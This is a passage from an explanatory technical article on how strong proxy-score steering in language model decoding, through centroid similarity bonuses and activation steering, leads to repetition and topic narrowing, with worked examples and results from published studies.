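# Proxy over-optimisation in language model decoding: repetition and topic narrowing

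## How decoding works and what a proxy score adds to it

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and decoding is the procedure that picks each piece. A designer who wants text about coffee can make this procedure favour pieces that raise a proxy score, a number that a computer can calculate and that stands in for a quality nobody can calculate. The score might measure how close each word is in meaning to "coffee". A mild preference for high scores often works. With a strong preference, the score keeps rising while the text gets worse, and the text ends up repeating a phrase until it hits the length limit or staying on one very narrow subject. Raising the score past the point where true quality starts to fall is called over-optimisation, and the resulting state of the text is called collapse.

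### From scores to words

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's vocabulary holds somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts it. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a logit, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. These are the next-token distribution: the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so a proxy that favoured all tokens equally would have no effect. (Statisticians also write logit(q) for ln(q/(1−q)), where q is a probability.)

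Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example in which a toy model with a four-word vocabulary continues the opening "So long and thanks for". The table shows their figures, plus a last column with the results of applying another method, top-p, to those figures.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 10 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
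| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". The program appends it to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the process repeats. Nothing is random, so the same opening always produces the same text. Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners don't use greedy decoding with large models because the output is generic and often repetitive. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), calls greedy decoding widely used and cites Google's report on its Gemini models. The two statements probably concern different uses, since output that never varies is useful for benchmark runs but not for chat products.

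The alternative is to sample, drawing the next token at random according to its probability. The weakness of plain sampling is that it can draw from the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely. If the tail holds 3% of the total probability, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the chance of drawing at least one implausible token in 500 is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is practically one. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

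Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely token, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. In the toy model, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95, so sampling is close to greedy decoding.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and samples from the set. With p = 0.9, the toy model keeps three words and drops "that". The size of the set changes from step to step. After "The capital of France is", *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92, so top-p with p = 0.9 would keep only that token. The lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* show how three methods continue "The city of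 Paris is". Greedy decoding produces the capital of France, pure sampling produces "accordion Tuesday gravel", and top-p produces a remark about stunning architecture.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and ranks them by the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose the most likely word after "all" had probability 0.5 and the most likely word after "the" had probability 0.8. Greedy decoding would choose "all" and end with a pair with probability 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. A beam of width two would also keep "the" and find a pair with probability 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.26. Beam search suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. Aboulalaâ reports that developers had largely abandoned it for conversation and creative writing by 2026.

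### Embeddings, cosine similarity and centroids

To reward "closeness in meaning", a program needs to represent meaning as numbers. An embedding maps an object, such as a word or a document, to a list of numbers (a vector), so that similar objects get nearby vectors. Boyd and Syed (2025), in *Embeddings*, note that the distance between vectors is a quantity, while the similarity of the objects is a subjective human judgement. Much of the trouble with semantic proxies comes from the difference between measured distance and judged similarity.

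The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A centroid is the average of several vectors. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, for example, represents a document by the mean of its word vectors. A semantic centroid is a centroid that a program uses as a target meaning.

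The mean of several word embeddings can be closer to some other word than to any of the words averaged. If "espresso" is at (1, 0) and "violin" is at (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to it. A third word at (0.6, 0.6), say "café", has a similarity of 1. The same problem arises in real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) avoided steering toward the mean of several guide words because it may lie in a region with a different meaning. Instead, at each step they scored a token by its similarity to the closest guide word that had not yet appeared.

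### Where a proxy can act

**On each token's score.** Wang and colleagues call this guided decoding: a function adjusts the next-token distribution before the decoder picks. Pascual and colleagues used about the simplest version possible. To the log-probability of each candidate token they added

λ · max(0, cosine similarity between the token and the guide word),

where λ, the steering strength, sets the weight of the proxy against the model's own probabilities. Take the toy model again, give "your" a similarity of 0.8 to some guide word and give the other three words zero. At λ = 2 the score of "your" rises from 0.1 to 1.7 and its probability from 0.15 to 0.46, so greedy decoding now writes "your" where it wrote "all". At λ = 10 the probability is above 0.99, and the model's own opinion of the sentence has almost no say.

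A program can also steer the text by changing the model's internal activations, the vectors that each layer computes and passes to the next. It adds a fixed vector λs, where s is a steering vector that corresponds to a topic or style and λ sets the size of the addition. The idea, as Wang and colleagues describe it, is that the network already encodes what it needs to produce the target text, so it doesn't need retraining. In Aboulalaâ's account, each token's logit is the dot product of a final summary vector h and a vector u belonging to that token. Adding λs to h therefore changes each logit by λ times the dot product of s and u, which amounts to a bonus on every token at once. If the program adds the vector at an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform it first, so the bonuses are harder to work out.

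One way to use a proxy score is to let the model write several complete texts undisturbed and keep the one that scores highest. Pascual and colleagues mention a related method, the re-ranking step that sometimes follows beam search, which can take account of properties of a whole sequence, such as its length. Selection pressure grows with the number of candidates. With only four ordinary texts to choose from, the program keeps an ordinary text, but with ten thousand it may well keep a very unusual one whose high score comes from something no reader would value. Even so, the model wrote every candidate on its own, whereas a bonus on token scores can steer it, step by step, towards text it would hardly ever produce by itself.

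### Goodhart's law and the true objective

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which tracks some quality well stops tracking it once people or programs push on the measure itself. The link between the two held in the cases people had observed, and hard optimisation produces cases unlike those. (Researchers distinguish several variants of the law, which differ in how the link breaks.)

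The goal of decoding here is text that a reader finds good and on topic. No formula exists for that, and asking readers is slow. To compare decoding methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had 20 people rate each of 200 finished passages per method, a total of 4,000 ratings for each method. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a decoder that consulted a reader about every candidate token would need ten million judgements, nearly all of them about unfinished sentences.

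Holtzman and colleagues point out that human ratings alone also fail to measure diversity, because a person who reads one passage can't tell whether the other 199 cover the same ground. They therefore combined the ratings with the model's probabilities. Pascual and colleagues relied partly on automatic measures, and described even the combination of them as an "(imperfect)" estimate of quality.

### Repetition and topic narrowing

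Repetition is the reuse of the same tokens or phrases within one text. In its extreme form, the loop, a span recurs verbatim, often until the text reaches the length limit. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, give several examples from a model they trained on Wikipedia articles and decoded greedily. In one, a man on a stricken craft says "We're going to crash" over and over. In another, the model lists a few languages and then writes "Portuguese" until the end. A milder case repeats a sentence structure with different details, as when a basketball player is named to some team on one date after another.

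Topic narrowing is a shrinking range of meaning across a text or set of texts, with or without repeated wording. Suppose a steered model has to write a story set in a café. If it writes "The coffee was hot. The coffee was hot. The coffee was hot.", that is repetition. If it writes "Espresso, latte, tea, mocha, cocoa", that is topic narrowing, even though no word occurs twice. A reader would stop reading either text at about the same point, but a program that only compares words will flag only the first.

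Methods that reduce repetition can leave topic narrowing in place. Welleck and colleagues note that random sampling produces fewer duplicate tokens but doesn't change the underlying model, which still often assigns higher probability to phrasings that are close in meaning.

### Entropy, perplexity and counts of repeated phrases

Entropy, one of two common measures computed from probabilities, describes how spread out a distribution is: H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all tokens. The toy distribution has an entropy of 1.21 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the maximum would be 1.39 if all four words were equally likely. At temperature 0.5, the entropy drops to about 0.9.

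Perplexity measures how predictable a whole text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually occur, so if every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. It is risky to treat lower values as better, as people usually do. Under GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for text from greedy decoding, which was full of loops. They argue that good output should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not below it. The choice of scoring model also matters. Pascual and colleagues used a separate model to avoid scoring the generator's text with its own predictions.

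The other two measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the number of all n-grams in the text. Welleck and colleagues defined the reverse measure, the share of repeated n-grams:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams ÷ number of all n-grams).

For a single text and the same n, the two add up to one. Take the ten words "the tea was hot and the tea was hot again". Six of the ten words are different, so distinct-1 is 0.6. There are seven runs of four words, and "the tea was hot" occurs twice among them, which leaves six different ones. So seq-rep-4 is 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14. The same arithmetic for a loop and for a list of drinks, also of ten words each, gives this:

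| Ten-word text | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | seq-rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tea was hot and the tea was hot again | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| tea is hot tea is hot tea is hot tea | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| espresso latte tea mocha cocoa chai cortado macchiato cappuccino americano | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The list of drinks gets a perfect score on all three, which is why some measures compare meanings instead of words.

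Welleck and colleagues found that human writing had a seq-rep-4 of 0.006, or 0.6%, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The conventionally trained model in the same experiment reached 44.2% with greedy decoding and 52.3% with beam search. Each text was a 100-token continuation containing 97 runs of four tokens, so the human figure means about one repeated run in every two continuations, and the greedy figure about 43 in each. Humans repeat a whole sentence back to back even less often, and Xu, Liu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02% in the same collection. Pascual and colleagues cite Welleck's 0.6% figure as the reference for their own generated texts, but it was measured on 100-token stretches of encyclopaedia prose. A longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase, and a song with a chorus would exceed the figure even though its repetition is deliberate.

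## Rewarding tokens for similarity to a semantic centroid

To steer a text toward a semantic centroid, a program needs two numbers for every token w at every step: the model's probability p(w), and the similarity s(w), which is the cosine between the token's embedding and the centroid. The program then samples from a new distribution,

p′(w) = p(w) · exp(λ · s(w)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(w) · exp(λ · s(w)) over the whole vocabulary, so that the new probabilities add up to one. This amounts to adding λ · s(w) to each logit, much as Pascual and colleagues did with a guide word in place of the centroid.

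Because of the exponential, small differences in similarity have a large effect when λ is large. At λ = 10, if one token's similarity to the centroid is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other token is multiplied by 2.7. A difference of 0.5 multiplies it by 148.

### Why the average similarity can only rise

Write s̄ for the average similarity of the next token under p′. Differentiating the rule with respect to λ gives

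dp′(w)/dλ = p′(w) · (s(w) − s̄).

Tokens that are more similar than the current average gain probability, and tokens that are less similar lose it. Multiplying both sides by s(w) and summing over the vocabulary gives the rate at which the average itself changes:

ds̄/dλ = Σ p′(w) · s(w) · (s(w) − s̄) = Var(s).

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only when every token the model might write has the same similarity. Otherwise, raising λ raises the average similarity, for any model and any centroid. This holds whatever the quality of the text, so a designer who raises λ and sees the score rise can't conclude that the text got better.

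The proof covers a single step after a given text. Over a whole reply, each steered word changes what the model predicts next, so the total could in principle fall, though it didn't in the experiments below.

In this invented example, the centroid comes from some texts about the sea, and the model has five candidates for the next word. The number in brackets is each word's similarity to the centroid, and the last column is the chance that two independent draws pick the same word.

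| λ | man (0.1) | price (0) | water (0.6) | boat (0.7) | sea (0.9) | Average similarity | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

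Mild steering makes the choice of words more varied. At λ = 2 the model's favourites, "man" and "price", have lost probability to words that it considered less likely, so the distribution is flatter than before and two draws agree less often. At λ = 5 the variety is back to about where it started, but with a different set of words. Strong steering then destroys it. Between λ = 10 and λ = 20 the average similarity climbs by only 0.07, because hardly any variance remains to drive it, while the chance of agreement goes from about a half to nine in ten. (The KL divergence from the model's own distribution grows all the while.)

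Greedy decoding turns the gradual shift into jumps. It picks "man" until λ reaches about 1.4, then "water" until about 4.6, and "sea" above that. It never picks "boat", although "boat" is closer to the centroid than "water".

The example leaves out grammar. At many points in a real sentence, the model gives one word nearly all the probability. Suppose "of" has a probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0, while "sea" has a probability of one in a million and a similarity of 0.9. The two score equally at λ ≈ 15. Below that, steering mostly affects which noun appears where a noun was already likely, but above it, topic words start to replace grammatical words such as "of". The threshold depends on the model and the embeddings, but this is one reason to expect that text survives moderate steering quite well and then deteriorates over a fairly short range of λ.

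### What the best-scoring text looks like

The highest-scoring text depends on how the program turns token similarities into a score.

If the proxy adds up the tokens' similarities to the centroid, the highest-scoring text repeats the token nearest the centroid. In the example above, writing "sea" ten times scores 9.0, and replacing any of them with another word lowers the total. A bonus on each token's logit is a proxy of this kind because the bonuses add up over the text.

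The program could instead average the embeddings of all the words and take the cosine between that average and the centroid. If the centroid is at (1, 0) and two words are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each word alone has a cosine of 0.8, so a text that repeats either of them scores 0.8. A text that alternates them has the average (0.8, 0), which points in the same direction as the centroid, so it scores 1. Repeating a third word at (0.95, 0.31), which is closer to the centroid than either of the two, scores only 0.95. The optimum is now a small set of related words whose deviations from the centroid cancel out. Averaging ignores order, so such a text can be a loop of two words or a list such as "espresso, latte, tea".

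The reward for variety comes entirely from the division in the cosine. The repeating text and the alternating text both have an average dot product of 0.8 with the centroid. But alternation shortens the averaged vector from 1 to 0.8, and dividing by this smaller length raises the score. A program that skips the division doesn't reward variety, because the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, so each word contributes to the score separately.

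In *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018) wanted to reward a chatbot's replies for similarity to the user's message while beam search was still building them. They chose the dot product because it splits into a score for each word, so it takes little computation to update. The same property means that repeating a single word maximises the semantic part of their objective, and the model's own probabilities have to prevent this.

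The two-vector example has a real counterpart in automatic summarisation. Gholipour Ghalandari (2017), in *Revisiting the Centroid-based Method*, selected sentences from 50 clusters of ten news articles each, using the centroid of all the sentences in a cluster as the target. The older method scores each sentence by its own cosine similarity to the centroid and takes the best ones. This tends to select near-duplicates, so implementations usually add a filter that rejects a sentence too similar to one already in the summary. Gholipour Ghalandari instead scored the summary as a whole, adding at each step the sentence that brought the combined vector closest to the centroid. The figures are ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in human reference summaries that also occur in the machine's summary.

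| Scoring | With redundancy filter | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence alone | 37.91 | 35.54 |
| The summary as a whole | 38.55 | 38.58 |

Removing the filter lowered performance by 2.4 points when the method scored sentences individually, but did not lower it when the method scored the whole summary. People had written all the sentences, so the worst possible outcome was a redundant summary, but a language model that generates text token by token can produce much worse output.

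Scoring the whole text doesn't solve the problem for a language model either. The model repeats a handful of words instead of one, and the score has less influence on each new word as the text grows, because the hundredth word moves the average by only a hundredth of the distance between them. By then, any patterns the early words set are already in the context.

### Chatbots that list drinks

The most complete experiments on this kind of steering used chatbots that are now outdated. Baheti and colleagues showed that it can help a recurrent network trained on film subtitles, a type of model prone to answers such as "I don't know". When decoding included bonuses for semantic similarity and for matching topics, crowdworkers agreed that 53% of the bot's replies added something to the conversation, against 43% for the better of two rival methods. Plausibility did not differ significantly.

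The result depended partly on the system generating 200 candidates and using a separate model to pick a plausible one. With ten candidates and no such step, the share of plausible replies fell from 45% to 35%. Baheti and colleagues had also set the strength of the bonuses by checking what worked best on 12 test messages, so their results cover the useful range of λ and don't show what happens beyond it.

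In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) explored that range. They trained their chatbot, also a recurrent network, on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, and then on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers play characters getting to know each other. The target was a centroid of the partner's last message, computed by taking a weighted average of its word embeddings and removing the direction that sentences generally share. At each step of beam search, every word in the vocabulary received a bonus of λ times its cosine similarity to that target.

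One test question was whether the bot often went for coffee. Without steering, the bot replied that it did when it wasn't playing the piano, which has a similarity of −0.02 to the question. At λ = 5 it replied "I do, usually at starbucks", which is clearly a better answer and has a similarity of 0.40. At λ = 8 the similarity rose to 0.59, but the reply, "Not usually, especially when you drink latte", no longer made sense. At λ = 11 the similarity was 0.72, and the bot listed "espresso, latte, tea, etc."

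See and colleagues then had over 100 crowdworkers per setting chat with the bot for six turns and rate it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 4, or 1 to 3 for avoiding repetition. The bottom row shows the similarity for human replies in the dataset and the ratings for conversations between two people.

| λ | Similarity | Engaging | Fluent | Makes sense | Listens | Avoids repetition |
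|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.14 | 2.84 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.01 | 3.72 | 3.73 | 3.37 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.88 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.27 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.78 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.10 | 2.54 | 2.70 | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| Human | 0.17 | 3.31 | 3.66 | 3.84 | 3.64 | 2.90 |

This is over-optimisation, because the proxy rises at every step while every rating falls from λ = 0 onward. The drop in engagingness between λ = 0 and λ = 5 could be chance, given that there were about 100 raters and they differed widely. The drops at λ = 10 and λ = 13 are far too large to be chance.

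The human row suggests that maximising similarity was the wrong target. People's replies have an average similarity of 0.17 to the message they answer, and the unsteered bot was already at 0.14. A good reply is somewhat related to the message but also adds something new, so the desirable similarity is well below the maximum. The reweighting rule cannot represent this, and at λ = 5 the similarity was already more than twice the human figure.

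The steering was meant to make the bot respond to what its partner had just said. But people rated it no better a listener at λ = 13 than at λ = −10, which steered it away from the partner's topic.

Before the study, See and colleagues had read 100 replies and judged that the bot was less likely to ignore the user at λ = 5 than without steering. The crowdworkers disagreed slightly. See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers mind slightly nonsensical replies more than they do, and generic, unrelated replies less. The coffee replies make the researchers' preference for steering easy to understand, but they also show how much single replies about one topic can mislead a designer.

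The bot probably listed drinks instead of repeating "latte" because See and colleagues had switched on repetition controls. As shown above, repeating one word maximises the per-token bonus. But the decoder could not reuse a content word from its current reply or its earlier ones, or any two-word sequence from its current reply. Once it had used the best word, the next best was another drink. This is an inference, since there was no run at high λ without the controls. See and colleagues do report that they also had to forbid two-word sequences from the partner's message, because otherwise the bot repeated that message back.

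Their attempt to steer the same bot toward asking questions fits the explanation. They gave the bonus to question words and the question mark, and strong steering produced either a loop ("What???????") or a list ("Who? When? How?"). The content-word control would not have stopped the question mark from recurring, because it is not a content word.

Ratings for avoiding repetition also fell from 2.96 to 2.71 as λ rose, even though the measured rate of repeated phrases stayed near zero. Perhaps conversations that kept returning to one subject felt repetitive to people even without repeated phrases.

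### Keyword2Text

A larger model fails in a similar way. Pascual and colleagues tested their method, Keyword2Text, on GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters. They chose a deliberately hard task, generating 90 tokens that include five unrelated keywords with no starting text. They used top-p sampling with p = 0.9 and repeated each experiment ten times.

With a constant λ, the keywords appeared 12% of the time at λ = 5, 73% at 10 and 95% at 20. The share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 2.4% without steering to 3.3%, 8.7% and 13.4% respectively. Giving the bonus to the keywords alone, without their neighbours in meaning, produced more than twice as much repetition at λ = 20 (33.0%) and fewer of the keywords. A plausible reason is that when many related words receive the bonus, the model can collect it in many ways, including some that form a sentence.

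To guarantee that every keyword appears, Pascual and colleagues let the strength grow during generation. At step t it is

λ₀ · exp(c · (t − r) / (T − k − r)),

where r is the step at which the last keyword appeared, T is the maximum length, k is the number of keywords still missing and c is a constant that sets the speed of growth. When only k places remain, the strength becomes infinite and the program forces the words in. The method can return to the model's own probabilities once all the keywords are there. The table shows the effect of the starting strength λ₀, with the variation between runs after the ± sign.

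| λ₀ | Perplexity | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.4 ± 4.5 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 70.5 ± 7.1 | 6.4% |
| 15 | 109.5 ± 24.2 | 10.5% |
| 20 | 235.8 ± 352.2 | 10.6% |
| 25 | 135.8 ± 44.9 | 9.9% |
| 30 | 310.3 ± 366.8 | 9.5% |

Repetition triples as λ₀ increases to 15, then stops rising. This is probably because a keyword loses its bonus once it has appeared, so a stronger bonus makes the keywords appear sooner and the rest of the text is generated without it. Perplexities for λ₀ above 15 are too erratic to rank. At 20 and 30 their variation exceeds their average, which suggests that a few runs had very high perplexity.

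These figures all come from Guide Closest, Pascual and colleagues' method of scoring a token by its similarity to the closest keyword. They also tried Guide All, which sums a token's similarities to all the keywords. At λ₀ = 5, 30.0% of four-token sequences were repeats with Guide All, compared with 3.5% with Guide Closest. In a 90-token text, that is about 26 repeated sequences instead of three.

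Guide All is equivalent to centroid steering. The sum of a token's cosines to several keywords equals a constant times its cosine to the centroid of the keywords' vectors, each scaled to length one. Pascual and colleagues note this equivalence in the footnote that warns against steering toward the mean.

The constant makes Guide All stronger at the same λ₀, which complicates the comparison. For five keywords at right angles to each other, the constant is √5, so λ₀ = 5 acts like a strength of about 11 on the centroid. The constant can't exceed 5, which would make the strength 25. But Guide Closest at λ₀ = 25 repeated only 9.9% of its sequences, so the extra strength probably explains at most part of the 30.0%.

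The rest may come from how the bonus changes after a word is written. Under Guide Closest, a keyword itself gets the highest bonus, and writing it cancels that bonus. Under Guide All, the highest bonus can go to a word near the centroid that isn't a keyword. Writing that word doesn't remove any keyword from the list, so its bonus is just as high at the next step. A model also becomes more inclined to repeat a word each time the word occurs, which makes the problem worse. Pascual and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a fixed centroid is a particularly bad target for a bonus that never expires.

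Guide All also had the lowest perplexity of the four versions compared, at 39.7 against 58.4 for Guide Closest, so a designer who chose by perplexity alone would have picked the most repetitive version.

The method improved GPT-2's output when used carefully. In a final test, Pascual and colleagues generated news articles from keywords and the first 30 words of a real article, with λ₀ = 5 and a mixture of beam search and sampling. Steering cut repetition from 11.5% to 1.0%, slightly below the 1.3% in the journalists' own articles. Human raters found the steered articles as fluent as the unsteered ones and more consistent. The list of keywords kept changing the model's target, which a single centroid can't do.

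### Tests on later models

GPT-2 is an old model that loops easily even without steering. In *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023) tried a more sophisticated method related to the centroid rule on a Chinese dialogue model. They steered toward the average of several vectors for attributes such as an emotion or a speaking style. Unlike the chatbots above, the model learned the embeddings for this purpose during training and recomputed the target at every step from the text so far. On a scale of 1 to 4, two raters found the replies more interesting than those of the unsteered model (2.37 against 2.04) but slightly less sensible (3.28 against 3.46). This is a milder trade-off than the one in See and colleagues' study, but Zhang and colleagues chose a steering strength that would work well.

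The closest recent test is by Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025), in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*. They had two 2024 models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, summarise news articles with a focus on a given topic. Each topic was a list of 25 words, which became 75 to 125 tokens after they added variants such as capitalised forms. They then added a constant c to the logit of every token on the list. This is the reweighting rule with λ = c and s(w) equal to 1 for listed tokens and 0 for all others.

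Up to moderate values of c, the summaries used more topic words and two standard quality scores stayed level. Beyond c = 10, the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words and were no longer fluent or coherent. This is expected, since a constant of 10 multiplies a token's odds by about 22,000. Braun and colleagues mention the breakdown only in passing, without figures, and they evaluated the summaries only with automatic scores. Still, the two transformers failed at about the same strength as a recurrent network from 2019 did on a different task.

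They also found a simple remedy, which is to give the bonus only to topic words that already have a minimum probability, such as 0.005, and to lift those words to the top of the ranking. This increased the use of topic words without lowering any of the quality scores. In the earlier example, where "of" was nearly certain and "sea" had one chance in a million, "sea" would get no bonus, so "of" would remain nearly certain however strong the steering was. The threshold protects grammar, but summaries of 80 to 90 tokens are too short to show whether it also keeps a long text from constantly returning to one subject.

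A word list isn't a centroid, and a brief search found no tests of the cosine rule itself on models from 2025 or 2026. The derivation at the start of this section holds for any model, so the similarity at a given step will rise with λ on current models too. It is unknown how strongly a current model can be steered before its text gets worse.

### Tokens that lie close to every centroid

Even without over-optimisation, the word closest to a centroid may have little to do with the topic, because in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions some points, called hubs, are near neighbours of almost all the others. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) count a point as a hub if it is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, ten times as many as if being neighbours were always mutual.

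Hubs arise because distances in high dimensions tend to be nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random points. The distances vary widely in three dimensions, but in 300 dimensions none is below 20 and most are around 25. When all points are about equally far away, a tiny difference decides which is nearest, so a point slightly closer to the mean of all the data is the nearest neighbour of many others. A centroid is an average, so it also tends to lie closer to the overall mean than single words do, near the hubs.

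A related problem is anisotropy, which means that the vectors don't spread out evenly in all directions but share a common one. An invented example shows what that does to a centroid. Let every word vector consist of a shared part of length 1 and a part of its own of length 2, with all these parts at right angles. Two different words then have a cosine of 0.2. Now average 25 words. The shared part survives intact, while the individual parts largely cancel and shrink to a length of 0.4. The similarities to this centroid are:

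| Token | Cosine to the centroid | After removing the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| one of the 25 words | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| any other word | 0.42 | 0 |
| a token with only the shared part | 0.93 | none left to compare |

The centroid is barely more similar to its own words than to the rest of the vocabulary, and a token with no meaning is closer to it than any of them. At λ = 10, that token's probability relative to the centroid's own words would rise by a factor of about 90. Two centroids built from sets of 25 words with no words in common would have a cosine of 0.86 to each other. Real topics are less extreme, because words about the sea, for example, also share something that doesn't cancel in the average.

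The shared direction seems to align largely with function words such as "the" and "of". Baheti and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the strongest common component of sentence embeddings has a high cosine similarity to common function words. They subtracted this component before computing similarities and gave frequent words less weight in the average. See and colleagues used the same embeddings, and the subtraction may be why their bot at λ = 11 listed drinks rather than articles and prepositions.

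Large language models also have hubs, and Nielsen and colleagues found that some are harmless and others harmful. They gave 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections to five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 passages. These hubs were tokens such as commas, line breaks, "the" and "and", which are common in text, so it was correct to predict them often. When the top prediction of one model, Pythia, was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time on one collection, compared with 28% when it was not. Nielsen and colleagues advise against removing these harmless hubs.

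The harmful ones appeared when they compared the models' internal vectors with each other by ordinary distance, as a program does when it computes a token's similarity to a centroid. Those hubs are near neighbours of many points without being related to them in meaning, and Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for them before relying on any such comparison. (Nearly equal distances were not always the cause, to their surprise.)

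The reweighting rule includes both kinds of hub. The useful ones are in p(w), where they keep sentences grammatical, and the misleading ones are in s(w). Raising λ increases the weight on s(w) only. Neither See and colleagues nor Pascual and colleagues counted how many of their steered words were hubs, so we don't know how much of the damage at high λ comes from hubs.

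## Adding a concept vector to the model's activations

A program can also steer toward a centroid by changing the activations that the model computes while predicting the next token. Researchers have tested this method, called activation steering, on much newer models than the chatbots and GPT-2 in the last section. Strong steering ruins the text here too, but the measured topic score doesn't always keep rising as the text gets worse.

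### From pairs of texts to a vector

The standard method is Contrastive Activation Addition. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried it on Meta's Llama 2 family of models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method has four steps.

1. Collect pairs of texts in which one text has the property in question and the other lacks it, such as a factual answer and an invented one.
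2. Feed each text to the model and record the activation at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first in every pair and average the differences. The result is the steering vector s.
4. During generation, add λs to the activation at that layer for every token after the user's prompt. A negative λ steers away from the property.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so s = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the centroid of the activations with the property and μ₋ is the centroid of those without it. Setting λ = 1 moves an activation in the direction from μ₋ to μ₊, by the distance between them.

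Subtracting the second centroid removes the part the two centroids share. In the last section's invented example, a token with only this shared part had a cosine of 0.93 to the centroid of 25 words, but its cosine to the difference between two such centroids is 0.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) built vectors of this kind for 50 news topics. They paired each topic's description with the descriptions of the other 49, so the vector points from the average of the other topics towards the chosen one. Braun and Bahrainian also worked on the word-list bonus described above.

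The program usually adds the vector in the middle or later layers, and the remaining layers process the changed activation. The model can then express the concept in a way that suits the sentence, which a bonus on single words can't do. Adding the vector at the last step would amount to the token bonus again.

Steering also has no explicit score to maximise. Adding λs to the activation raises its dot product with s by λ times the squared length of s, but this increase follows from arithmetic alone, so a designer can't learn anything about the text from it. The designer has to score the finished text separately to find out whether the steering worked.

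### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of topic narrowing is a demonstration that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in 2024. Its researchers had found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active whenever the model processed a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they increased this activity. The intervention was of the same kind as adding a concept vector, although the researchers had not found this combination by subtracting two averages.

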